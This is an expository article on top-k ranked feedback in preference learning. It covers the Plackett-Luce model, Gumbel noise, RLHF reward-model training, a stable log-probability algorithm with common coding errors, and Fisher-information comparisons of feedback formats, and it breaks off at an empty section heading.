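# Top-k ranked feedback in preference learning

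## Kinds of comparison feedback and the idea of utility

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. These choices are comparisons, such as when a voter orders the candidates on a ballot, a shopper picks one car out of five, or an annotator marks the better of two chatbot answers. A statistician can use many such choices to estimate how much people like each option. Top-k ranked feedback is one format for these comparisons, in which a person sees several options and ranks the best k, leaving the rest unordered. Feng and Tang (2022) study a general form of this setting in which participants can be shown different sets of options.

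The format matters for language models because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train a model on people's judgements of its outputs. RLHF normally uses pairs, but an annotator who has read four answers could report much more than which of two is better. Much of the research on ranked feedback is about how useful that extra ordering is.

### What each format records

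Suppose an annotator compares four responses, A, B, C and D, to a prompt asking the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. On this occasion, she likes B best, then D, then A, then C. The question she is asked determines how much of this order the dataset records.

| Question | Recorded answer | Pairs the answer implies | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better, A or B? (pairwise comparison) | B | B over A | 1 |
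| Which of the four is best? (single-best label) | B | B over A, B over C, B over D | 3 |
| Which two are best, in order? (top-2 ranking) | B, D | the same three, plus D over A and D over C | 5 |
| What is the order of all four? (full ranking) | B, D, A, C | the same five, plus A over C | 6 |

The top-2 ranking leaves out only the comparison between A and C. The annotator may well have a preference between them but was not asked for it, so the missing comparison is not a tie. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) addresses the same gap in questionnaires where some people number their first few choices and leave the other boxes blank. If the last number a respondent wrote is 3, every blank item is entered as a 4, and the blanks then count only as items that the respondent passed over. A top-3 ranking of four options has no gap, because the last place follows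 by elimination.

A ranking of the top k of n options places each ranked option above all n − k unranked ones and also orders the k ranked options among themselves. It therefore implies k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. With nine responses, a single-best label implies 8 pairs, a top-2 ranking 15 and a full ranking 36.

Those 8, 15 or 36 pairs are dependent, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate observations. If the four responses are equally good and the annotator in effect picks at random, B comes first one time in four, whereas three independent coin tosses, one for each of B's pairs, would all favour B only one time in eight. The three pairs are dependent because they come from a single choice, and whatever made B look good at that moment affects all of them. The pairs from a full ranking are even more dependent. Six unconstrained comparisons among four options could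 turn out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are orderings; the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Engineers ran into this problem with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built with RLHF. Annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which makes 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts that shuffling these pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated led the model to overfit, learning accidental features of particular prompts. The engineers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaging over them. Counting implied pairs therefore tends to overstate how much information a ranking provides, and calculating by how much requires a model of how people choose.

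### Why people compare instead of scoring

Scoring each response from 1 to 5, the obvious alternative to comparison, requires a scale that keeps the same meaning across annotators and over time. One annotator's 4 may be another's 3, and a single annotator can be stricter on some days than on others. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone describes a judge who, in a generous mood, may see more excellence than usual in both of two handwriting samples. Separate scores would both rise, but a comparison of the samples would not change, because the shift is common to both and cancels out.

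Thurstone also described an opposite effect, a disturbance that comparison itself introduces. A very fine sample can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone, which exaggerates the difference. He expected this effect to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and stronger for lifted weights or shades of grey.

A second reason is that it is hard to write down exactly what one wants. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a designer who specifies a goal by hand has to turn vague aims into an exact formula, and that a poor formula invites reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing what the designer meant. Asking people for preferences is much more straightforward. It is also easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert gives as one of the main intuitions for why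 preference data works.

Comparisons don't record how good the responses are in absolute terms. If all four explanations of the blue sky are wrong, one of them is still the best of the four, and the record looks just as it would if all were excellent. The strength of a preference usually disappears too. Some interfaces ask how much better one response is, and one early RLHF project used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but its training step kept only the direction. Scores can also be converted into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Lambert describes training on relative judgements as the common practice, but that doesn't prove that scores would do worse.

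### Utility, and why it comes with noise

To turn choices into estimates, a statistician assigns each option a utility, a number v that is higher the more people like the option. Utility alone is too rigid a model. If B had utility 2 and A had utility 1, everyone would always choose B over A, and a single contrary answer would prove the utilities wrong.

Thurstone started from the observation that one person, shown the same pair on successive occasions, gives different judgements. He concluded that the quality a person perceives in an object fluctuates around a typical value. He then extended the idea from one judge making many comparisons to a group of judges who each compare every pair once. For this, he also had to assume that the group does not split into camps prejudiced for or against some feature of the samples.

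The modern version is the random utility model. On each occasion every option gets its utility plus a random amount of noise,

U = v + noise,

and the person picks the option with the highest total. The noise stands for mood, misreading, differences of taste between people, and whatever else the analyst has not measured.

Noise accounts for inconsistent answers, and it also makes it possible to estimate how far apart two utilities are. If B has the higher utility and there is no noise, B beats A every time, so no amount of data could show whether its lead is 0.1 or 10. When answers are noisy, A wins often if B's lead is small and rarely if it is large, so the share of comparisons that A wins is a measure of the lead.

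The analyst still has to choose a shape for the noise. Thurstone used the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Allison and Christakis instead give each option an independent draw from an extreme-value distribution (also called a Gumbel distribution), which is lopsided, with one tail longer than the other. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic curve, and for two options the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Writing w = exp(v) for the weight of an option,

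P(B over A) = w(B) / (w(A) + w(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(B) − v(A)))).

If v(B) = 2 and v(A) = 1, the weights are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the probability that B wins is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. In practice, analysts usually work backwards from the results. If B wins 73 of 100 comparisons, they infer that v(B) is about 1 higher than v(A).

Utilities of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73. Only differences between utilities matter, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and a single utility means nothing by itself. Allison and Christakis note that models with normal noise take more computing and typically give very similar results. Extreme-value noise is also convenient because the same weights give the probability of a whole ranking, one place at a time.

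### Reward models and policies

RLHF usually uses two models. The policy writes the responses and is the model that RLHF is meant to improve. Its name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which serves as the utility of that response.

Reward models are trained directly on preference data. Engineers typically start from a language model and add a small output layer that produces one score. For each pair of responses an annotator has compared, they put the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the model to make the annotator's choice more probable. The loss they minimise is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. The scores are inferred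 from the comparisons rather than supplied by anyone, just as a lead of 1 was inferred from 73 wins in 100.

The policy learns from the annotators' preferences indirectly, through the reward model. It generates responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a frozen copy of the initial policy. Any error in the reward model becomes part of the policy's training objective. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preferences.

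The policy also influences the comparisons later used to train it. Practitioners prefer to have annotators compare responses from the policy or a closely related model, because language models differ in how they write and a reward model is more reliable on text similar to its training data.

This arrangement does not require pairs. Yu and colleagues' definition of learning from preferences allows for preferences among two or more alternatives. A ranking of four responses can replace a pair, provided that the training step has a formula for rankings of that length.

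### Notation

In each question, one person sees an option set S of n options and ranks the best k of them. For a language model, the options are responses to the same prompt. A single-best label has k = 1, a pairwise comparison has n = 2 and k = 1, and a ranking with k = n − 1 already fixes the complete order.

Many research papers use K for the number of responses shown, which is n in the notation above. In Lambert's account of InstructGPT, K ranges from 4 to 9, and k also equals n because the annotators ranked every response they saw. The "K-wise" loss in the same book applies to a ranking of all K responses. Allison and Christakis use J for the number of items and K for the number of different ranks a respondent assigns, which can be smaller than J if there are ties.

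### Where the ideas came from

Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit. His paper covers weights and shades of grey, but also handwriting, children's drawings and opinions on disputed public issues. He gave each object a position on a scale and a spread around it. The Bradley-Terry formula originated separately. Ernst Zermelo used it in the 1920s to rate tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it again in 1952.

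R. Duncan Luce extended the analysis of choice from pairs to larger sets in 1959. Under his choice axiom, the relative preference for two options does not depend on which other options are available. If people choose B over A three times as often as the reverse, they should also choose B three times as often as A from a set of ten that includes both. The axiom is the most contestable assumption in the subject, but it makes one weight per option sufficient for every possible option set.

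*The Analysis of Permutations* (Plackett, 1975) defines a probability distribution over all r! orderings of r objects and applies the results to voting data, among other things. The distribution can have up to r! − 1 parameters, or 23 for four options. The Plackett-Luce model uses one utility per option, and since only the differences between utilities matter, four options need just three free parameters. A second or third choice can help estimate how good the favourite is only because the same utilities apply to every place in the ranking.

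Economists came to these ideas by studying single choices. Daniel McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on work by Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to build a practical model of how people choose among distinct alternatives. In 1981 Beggs, Cardell and Hausman extended his model to rankings, using people's rankings of hypothetical vehicles to estimate the demand for electric cars. Marketing researchers had independently developed the same model a few years earlier and called it the exploded logit. The economists called it the rank-ordered logit. According to the manual for *cmrologit*, a command in the statistics package Stata, both are other names for the Plackett-Luce model.

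Allison and Christakis believed they were the first to use it in sociology. Their example was a mail survey of 475 physicians about which kinds of life-sustaining treatment they would be more or less willing to withdraw. Much later, the developers of Starling, an early family of chatbots trained with RLHF, used a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model to fit a reward model to rankings.

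## Computing the probability of a top-k ranking

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks her favourite from all the options, then her favourite from those that are left, and continues until she has filled k places. At each pick, an option's probability of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of the options still available. The probability of the top-k ranking is the product of the probabilities of the k picks.

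### From one choice to k choices

Suppose the four explanations of the blue sky, A to D, have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their utilities are the natural logarithms of the weights, about 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The weights add up to 10, so A comes first with probability 4/10 = 0.4. Once A is removed, the weights add up to 6, so B comes second with probability 3/6 = 0.5. The top-2 ranking "A, then B" therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For the top-3 ranking "A, B, C", C must also beat D in the third stage, which has probability 2/3, so the ranking has probability 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.133.

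Four options allow twelve different top-2 rankings. Their probabilities, rounded to three places, are as follows.

| First place | then A | then B | then C | then D | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.171 | – | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.075 | – | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.022 | – | 0.1 |

The annotator in the earlier example put B first and D second. Under these weights, that answer has a probability of only 0.043, but the model gives every possible answer a probability above zero.

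For a ranking y1, y2, …, yk from an option set S, the general formula is

P(y1, …, yk | S) = w(y1)/W1 × w(y2)/W2 × … × w(yk)/Wk,

where Wj is the total weight of the options that have no place yet when stage j begins. W1 covers all n options, W2 leaves out y1, W3 leaves out y1 and y2, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute with:

log P = [v(y1) − log W1] + [v(y2) − log W2] + … + [v(yk) − log Wk].

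For "A, then B" the two terms are −0.92 and −0.69. They add up to −1.61, the logarithm of 0.2.

The unranked options appear only in the denominators. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show this by splitting each denominator into two sums, one over the ranked options not yet placed and one over the unranked options. (They write k for the number of options shown and m for the number ranked.) Larger weights on the unranked options lower the probability of the ranking, because the ranked options were less likely to beat them.

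The formula also covers simpler kinds of feedback. When k = 1, only the first factor, w(y1)/W1, remains, which is the probability of a single-best label. If there are also only two options, that factor is w(y1)/(w(y1) + w(y2)), the Bradley-Terry formula. When k = n − 1, only one option is left unranked, so a further stage would multiply the result by w/w = 1. A ranking of the top three options out of four therefore has the same probability as the full ranking it implies.

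Stopping after k stages gives the exact probability of a top-k ranking. The top-2 ranking "A, then B" can be completed as A, B, C, D, with probability 0.133, or as A, B, D, C, with probability 0.067. These add up to 0.2, the same probability that two stages gave directly. This holds for any n and k because the probabilities at each later stage add up to 1 whatever was chosen before. With nine responses and k = 2, stopping early avoids summing over the 5,040 possible orders of the seven unranked responses.

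### When the order within the top k is missing

Some interfaces ask people to tick their two favourites without saying which is better. The answer is an unordered set, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its possible orders. For the set {A, B}, the order "A, then B" contributes 0.2 and "B, then A" contributes 0.3 × 4/7 = 0.171, for a total of 0.371. Using 0.2 alone would assume that the annotator ranked A above B, which the annotator never said.

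Computing the probability that an option appears in the top two also requires a sum. A appears there with probability 0.716 and D with probability 0.235, so A is about three times as likely as D to make the list, although its weight is four times as large. This ratio shrinks as the list gets longer and reaches 1 when k = n, because every option is then on the list. For this reason, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, caution against reading weights as probabilities of inclusion.

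### Why Gumbel noise gives the same formula

The natural way to get a ranking from the random utility model is to draw noise once for each option and sort the options by utility plus noise. With independent Gumbel noise, the probability of a ranking is given exactly by the Plackett-Luce formula, even though this procedure doesn't choose in stages from the remaining options.

The proof replaces the noise with waiting times. An exponential waiting time is the time until an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. If the event has rate r, the probability of still waiting at time t is exp(−rt). Let E be a waiting time with rate 1. Then −log E has the Gumbel distribution, because

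P(−log E ≤ x) = P(E ≥ exp(−x)) = exp(−exp(−x)).

The total for option i is therefore

U(i) = v(i) − log E(i) = −log(E(i)/w(i)).

We call the ratio T(i) = E(i)/w(i) the arrival time of option i. A higher total means an earlier arrival, so sorting the options from highest to lowest total lists them in order of arrival. The arrival time is exponential with rate w(i), since P(T(i) > t) = P(E(i) > w(i)t) = exp(−w(i)t). In the example, A arrives at rate 4, B at rate 3, C at rate 2 and D at rate 1.

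For A to arrive first at time t, A must arrive at that moment while the other three are still to come. Adding up over all possible times gives

∫ 4 exp(−4t) × exp(−3t) × exp(−2t) × exp(−t) dt = ∫ 4 exp(−10t) dt = 4/10,

with the integrals running from 0 to infinity. The same calculation for any option gives w(i)/W1, the first factor of the formula. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves the single-choice result this way and credits the result itself to Holman and Marley.

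The later stages follow from the fact that exponential waiting times have no memory. Suppose A has arrived at time t. All that anyone can infer about B is that it has not arrived yet, and the probability that it takes at least s longer is

exp(−3(t + s)) / exp(−3t) = exp(−3s),

which is the distribution B started with. The same is true of C and D. The race for second place is therefore a new race between B, C and D at rates 3, 2 and 1, and B wins it with probability 3/6, whatever the value of t. Repeating the argument k times gives all k factors, which completes the proof.

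A direct calculation confirms the result for "A, then B". If B arrives at time t, A must have arrived earlier, and C and D must both come later:

∫ 3 exp(−3t) × (1 − exp(−4t)) × exp(−3t) dt = 3/6 − 3/10 = 0.2.

Kool and colleagues derive the general formula by induction on k. The key step uses the fact that the highest total is independent of which option has it. This is the memoryless property expressed in terms of utilities.

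### Why the stages do not separate under normal noise

Suppose B has utility 1, C has utility 0, and both have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a direct comparison, B beats C with probability 0.76. Now suppose A finishes first with a total of 0, and B and C compete for second place. B and C must both have totals below 0, which is less likely for B than for C and rules out most of the cases in which B would have been far ahead. B's chance of beating C falls to about 0.64. If A had won with a very low total, the chance would be close to one half.

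Under Gumbel noise the corresponding figure is 0.73 whatever total A won with. An analyst who uses Gumbel noise can therefore ignore A's total, while one who uses normal noise has to average over every total A might have had. For a ranking of k options with independent noise, this averaging takes k nested integrals, one for each ranked option. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, write the prefix probability for any random utility model as an integral over all the noise values that would lead to the observed ranking. The integral has a simple closed form when the noise is independent and Gumbel. Saha and Gopalan point out that for jointly normal noise, even the probability of a single choice from a larger set has no closed form.

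Yellott's 1977 paper shows that noise distributions other than the Gumbel also lead to the Bradley-Terry formula for pairwise comparisons. With three or more options, however, only the Gumbel reproduces Luce's choice probabilities, provided that every option gets an independent draw from the same distribution. The draws must also have the same spread, a condition that *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) states explicitly. *Generalized Thurstone models for ranking* (Yellott, 1980) explains that, in a random utility model, treating a ranking as a series of independent choices is equivalent to assuming Luce's axiom.

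The formula still holds if independence fails only because of a disturbance common to every option, such as Thurstone's example of a generous mood. The disturbance affects every option equally, so it cancels out of a ranking just as it does out of a comparison.

### Luce's choice axiom

The second stage uses probabilities for a set of three options, although the example began with a set of four. Luce's choice axiom connects the two. If C is the full set and S is any smaller set taken from it, then for every option i in S,

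P(i | S) = P(i | C) / (the sum of P(j | C) over all options j in S).

Removing options scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion, so that they again add to 1. B, C and D have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the favourite in the whole set. Without A, B's probability becomes 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is the value used in the second stage.

Luce proved that whenever the axiom holds, each option can be given a positive weight so that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. The weights are unique up to a common multiplier, so weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 describe the same annotator as 4, 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying every weight by 10 adds log 10 to every utility and leaves the differences between utilities unchanged. Analysts usually set one utility, or the average utility, to zero to fix the scale's starting point.

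Stretching the differences between utilities changes the ranking probabilities. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each utility by a temperature before putting it into the formula. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the utilities and squares the weights, which become 16, 9, 4 and 1. A's chance of coming first then rises from 0.4 to 16/30, or 0.53. As the temperature approaches zero, the ranking becomes certain. The temperature and the spread of the utilities cannot be estimated separately from rankings alone, so researchers commonly fix the temperature at 1 when estimating utilities.

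The example also shows the fixed odds that the axiom requires between any two options. A and B win with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 in the full set, and with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7 in a set of just the two, so the odds are 4 to 3 in both cases. The same odds apply to their order in a full ranking, where A finishes above B with probability 4/7 even though C and D may come between them. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Marco Lambrecht cites a 2019 result by Breitmoser that it is equivalent to Luce's axiom as long as every option has some chance of winning.

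Yellott's 1977 paper gives an intuitive reason to accept at least part of the axiom. Suppose a person chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses one drink from a tray with ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the probability of taking coffee should be the same both times. This requirement is weaker than Luce's axiom, but among random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy it in general. The axiom is much harder to defend when only the coffee is copied, and real choices can violate it.

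The axiom covers single choices, so extending it to rankings takes one more assumption, which Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen call Luce's Ranking Postulate in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*. Together, the two assumptions lead to the Plackett-Luce model. Here, the annotator fills the places from the top down. If she instead named the worst option first and worked upwards, the ranking probabilities would change. To keep the pairwise probabilities the same, the chance of naming an option as worst has to be proportional to 1/w. The order A, B, C, D then has probability 0.127, compared with 0.133 from the top down.

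Yellott's 1980 paper discusses a theorem of Block and Marschak that explains why such gaps are unavoidable. If a person ranks by successive choices in both directions and a random utility model describes those choices, the two directions can agree on every ranking only when the person is indifferent between all the options. The gap is small, though, and a computer search of the three-option case found no difference above 0.05. It arises because the Gumbel distribution is skewed, so reversing the scale produces noise skewed the other way.

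### A stable algorithm

Computing the formula directly, by exponentiating each utility and adding up the weights, can overflow when utilities are large. In 16-bit half-precision arithmetic, the largest number is 65,504, and exp(12) already exceeds it. If the utilities are all very negative, the weights all round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The remedy is to subtract the largest remaining utility, m, before exponentiating and to add it back afterwards:

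log W = m + log(the sum of exp(v(i) − m) over the remaining options).

This is the log-sum-exp trick. The largest term in the sum is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum lies between 1 and the number of remaining options. Small terms may still round to zero, but they have almost no effect on the total.

It is also more efficient to start with the unranked options and add the ranked ones from last place to first.

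```
def log_prob(v, ranked, unranked):
    L = logsumexp([v[i] for i in unranked])  # minus infinity if empty
    total = 0
    for i in reversed(ranked):
        L = logaddexp(L, v[i])
        total += v[i] - L
    return total
```

`logaddexp(a, b)` is the log-sum-exp of two numbers. For "A, then B", L starts at log 3, the log of the total for C and D. Adding B raises L to log 6 and contributes log 3 − log 6 = −0.69. Adding A raises it to log 10 and contributes log 4 − log 10 = −0.92. The two contributions sum to −1.61, as before.

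Each option enters the running total once, so the number of additions grows in proportion to n whatever the value of k. Computing every denominator from scratch would take kn − k(k − 1)/2 terms, which for a full ranking of nine responses is 45 instead of 9. Either way, the sums take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a reward model on nine responses. The difference matters more when a question covers thousands of products or search results.

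Working forwards by subtraction is algebraically correct and takes about the same amount of computation, but it can fail because of rounding. *Differentiable Random Partition Models* presents the formula in this form, with each new denominator equal to the old one minus the weight of the last winner. If the winner has utility 40 and the only other option has utility 0, the weights are about 2 × 10^17 and 1. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to a number that large leaves it unchanged, so subtracting the winner's weight gives zero, and the second stage divides by zero. The backward pass avoids this problem because it only adds.

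Training code often processes option sets of different sizes together and pads the smaller ones with empty slots. Each empty slot needs a utility of minus infinity, because a utility of 0 would make it an extra option with weight 1, as strong as D.

Unordered answers take more work. Adding up the orders is easy for a set of two, but a set of ten has more than 3.6 million of them. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) replaces the sum with a single integral. The idea is that every chosen option must have a higher total than the best of the unchosen ones. In terms of arrival times, the best of C and D arrives at rate 2 + 1 = 3, and A and B must both arrive before it:

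∫ 3 exp(−3t) × (1 − exp(−4t)) × (1 − exp(−3t)) dt = 1 − 3/7 − 3/6 + 3/10 = 0.371.

For a larger set, a computer can evaluate the integral numerically. It remains one-dimensional however many options the annotator ticked.

### Drawing rankings at random

The Gumbel proof also gives a method for simulating annotators. For each option, a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and adds −log(−log u) to the option's utility. It then ranks the options from highest to lowest total and keeps the first k. If the draws for A, B, C and D are 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the totals are about 1.20, 2.60, 1.06 and 0.67, and the simulated top-2 ranking is "B, then A".

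*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) describes this as a generalisation of the well-known method for drawing a single choice (k = 1). The program never has to compute a stage probability, and *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) observes that it needs only as many steps as a sort, on the order of n log n. Kool and colleagues adapted the method to draw distinct translations of a sentence from a language model without listing every possible translation. *PLR* (2026) used it to search for a good order for the worked examples in a language model's prompt, by drawing many orders, scoring them and refitting the weights to the best ones.

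Simulation is also a good way to test the probability code. Among 100,000 simulated top-2 rankings with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, 20,000 should be "A, then B", give or take a few hundred.

### Two common errors

A program that computes one softmax over all the options and multiplies the resulting probabilities wrongly leaves the first winner in the denominator for the second choice. It gives "A, then B" a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 instead of 0.2. The products for the twelve possible top-2 rankings add up to only 0.7, because the other 0.3 goes to impossible rankings such as "A, then A". In training, the error also penalises a high utility for A at the second stage, after A has already won.

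This mistake is easy to make when switching between two ways of writing the same stage. In the softmax form, the denominator includes the winner of the current stage and leaves out only the earlier winners. Tang and Feng use a different form, equivalent to

1 / (1 + the sum of exp(v(j) − v(winner)) over the other remaining options).

This sum omits the current winner because the 1 already accounts for it. For B in second place, the expression is 1/(1 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 0.5, as it should be. Copying the range of the sum from one form into the other gives the wrong answer.

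**Scoring an order among the unranked options.** A dataset has to store the unranked options in some order, even if the order means nothing. Suppose it stores the answer "A, then B" as the list A, B, C, D. A program that runs the full-ranking formula on that list will return 0.133, because it includes a third stage in which C beats D, a choice the annotator never made. With nine responses and k = 2, the same program would add six extra stages.

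The damage depends on where the stored order comes from. If it is random, C and D each come first about half the time, and the extra stage adds 0.405 to the loss in one case and 1.099 in the other, an average of 0.752. Equal weights for C and D would lower this average to 0.693, so training pulls the weights of unranked options towards each other without evidence that they are similar in quality. If the stored order is the order in which the responses appeared on the screen, the reward model learns to favour whatever tends to appear first. The correct calculation stops after k stages and keeps the unranked options in all k denominators.

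Dropping the unranked options would be wrong in the other direction. "A, then B" would have probability 4/7, as if C and D had never been shown, and the model would lose the four comparisons in which A or B was preferred to C or D. For a small option set, all of these mistakes are easy to detect by checking whether the probabilities of all possible top-k rankings add up to 1.

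## Measuring how much each extra rank tells

A full ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons, but these depend on each other, so the ranking provides less information than six independent comparisons. Under the Plackett-Luce model, if the four responses are equally good, a full ranking provides as much information as 3.83 independent comparisons, and a top-2 ranking provides as much as 2.83. These figures are based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely an analyst can estimate the utilities from a given kind of answer. Entropy is a cruder measure that gives an upper limit on how much information an answer can convey about anything.

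### Entropy as a ceiling

Entropy measures how hard an answer is to predict. If N answers are equally likely, the entropy is log2 N bits. When all the responses are equally good, a comparison of two has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice of the best of four has an entropy of 2 bits. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) counts the possible top-k rankings by multiplying the number of ways to choose k options by the k! ways to order them. Ranking the top two of four therefore has 6 × 2 = 12 possible answers, or 3.58 bits, and ranking all four has 24, or 4.58 bits.

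When the answers are not equally likely, the entropy is the sum of −P log2 P over all of them, which is always lower than if they were equally likely. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the entropy is 1.85 bits for the single-best label, 3.28 bits for the top-2 ranking and 4.15 bits for the full order.

The entropy of an answer is an upper limit on what an analyst can learn from it, and the actual amount may be much less. An annotator who ranks four responses at random without reading them also produces 4.58 bits per answer, none of which are about quality. Under the random utility model, every answer is partly noise, and entropy includes the noise as well as the signal.

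### The Fisher information of one choice

Fisher information depends on how strongly the probability of an answer responds to a small change in the utilities. Suppose B's utility is higher than A's by d, and B wins with probability p. If d increases slightly, the logarithm of the probability of the observed answer changes at a rate of 1 − p if B won and −p if A won. Fisher information is the average of the square of this rate:

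p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

The value of p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses are equally good, and it approaches zero as the result becomes certain. With N independent comparisons, the variance of a good estimate of d is about 1/(N × p(1 − p)). For the lead of 1 estimated earlier from 73 wins in 100, the standard error is about 0.23.

A choice among several options works the same way, except that there are now several utilities to estimate. The log-probability of choosing option y is v(y) − log W. Its slope with respect to v(i) is 1 − p(i) if i is the chosen option and −p(i) if it is not. These slopes average to zero, and their variances and covariances form the information matrix. The diagonal entry for option i is p(i)(1 − p(i)), and the entry for two different options i and j is −p(i)p(j). In matrix notation this is

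diag(p) − ppᵀ,

the covariance matrix of a softmax choice. A diagonal entry measures the information about one option's utility when the other utilities are already known. The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

### Adding the stages

The log-probability of a top-k ranking is a sum of k stage terms, so its slope is the sum of the k stage slopes. Squaring a sum normally produces cross terms between the stages. Here they average to zero, because the slope at each stage has mean zero whatever the annotator picked before. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, use the same property to bound the error of estimates from rankings. The information in a top-k ranking is therefore

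I(k) = the sum over stages j = 1, …, k of E[diag(pj) − pjpjᵀ],

where pj contains the choice probabilities among the options still available at stage j. The average is needed because different annotators leave different options for the later stages.

An extra stage cannot reduce this sum. For any numbers a(i) assigned to the options, the information that a stage adds in the direction of these numbers is the variance of the chosen option's number, which is never negative. Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek reach the same conclusion for sets of three and four products in *Rank-order conjoint experiments*. They write the information from a full ranking as the information from a single choice plus the information from the smaller sets that could remain, weighted by each set's probability.

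The guarantee holds only if the model is correct. If annotators choose the later places less carefully than the first, a model that treats all places alike can become less accurate as the rankings get longer.

### Four equally good responses

When m equally good options remain, each has probability 1/m, and the trace of the stage's information matrix is (m − 1)/m. For four responses the stages contribute 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. A pairwise comparison is a stage with m = 2, so its trace is 1/2. Dividing by this converts the running totals into numbers of pairwise comparisons:

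| Answer | Entropy (bits) | Pairs implied | Worth in random pairs | Worth per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Single best of four | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Top two of four | 3.58 | 5 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Full order of four | 4.58 | 6 | 3.83 | 0.96 |

The trace is enough to compare the formats here, even though it is only one number from a whole matrix. Because the four responses are equally good, the information is spread evenly over them, and the matrices for the different formats differ only by a multiplier. For this to hold, the compared pairs have to be chosen at random, since an analyst who always asked about A and B would learn nothing about C and D.

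An annotator who judges two separate pairs also reads four responses, and those pairs are together worth 2.0, which is more than a single-best label but less than a top-2 ranking. Two pairs and a single-best label both have an entropy of 2 bits, so entropy doesn't distinguish them. Their values differ because each response has a one-half chance of winning in a pair, which makes its diagonal entry 1/4, but a one-quarter chance in a choice among four, which makes the entry 3/16.

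An annotator who compares only A with B and C with D provides no evidence about whether A is better than C. The average of 2.0 doesn't reflect this gap because it assumes that other annotators receive different pairs, so that comparisons eventually link all the responses. A reward model can also partly fill the gap, because what it learns from other prompts affects the scores of all four responses.

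Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, derive a slightly lower value for the full order. Their variance for a ranking of four is 5/18 of the variance for a pair, which makes the ranking as informative as 3.6 pairs. The value is lower because their estimator replaces each ranking with its six implied pairs and weights these equally, which amounts to scoring the responses 3, 2, 1 and 0. At equal utilities, the slopes of the Plackett-Luce log-probability are 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The gap between third and last place is three times the gap between first and second, so evenly spaced scores lose about 6% of the information. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove more generally that fitting the full ranking formula gives a smaller variance in large samples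 than splitting rankings into pairs, which is what the InstructGPT engineers did.

### Larger option sets

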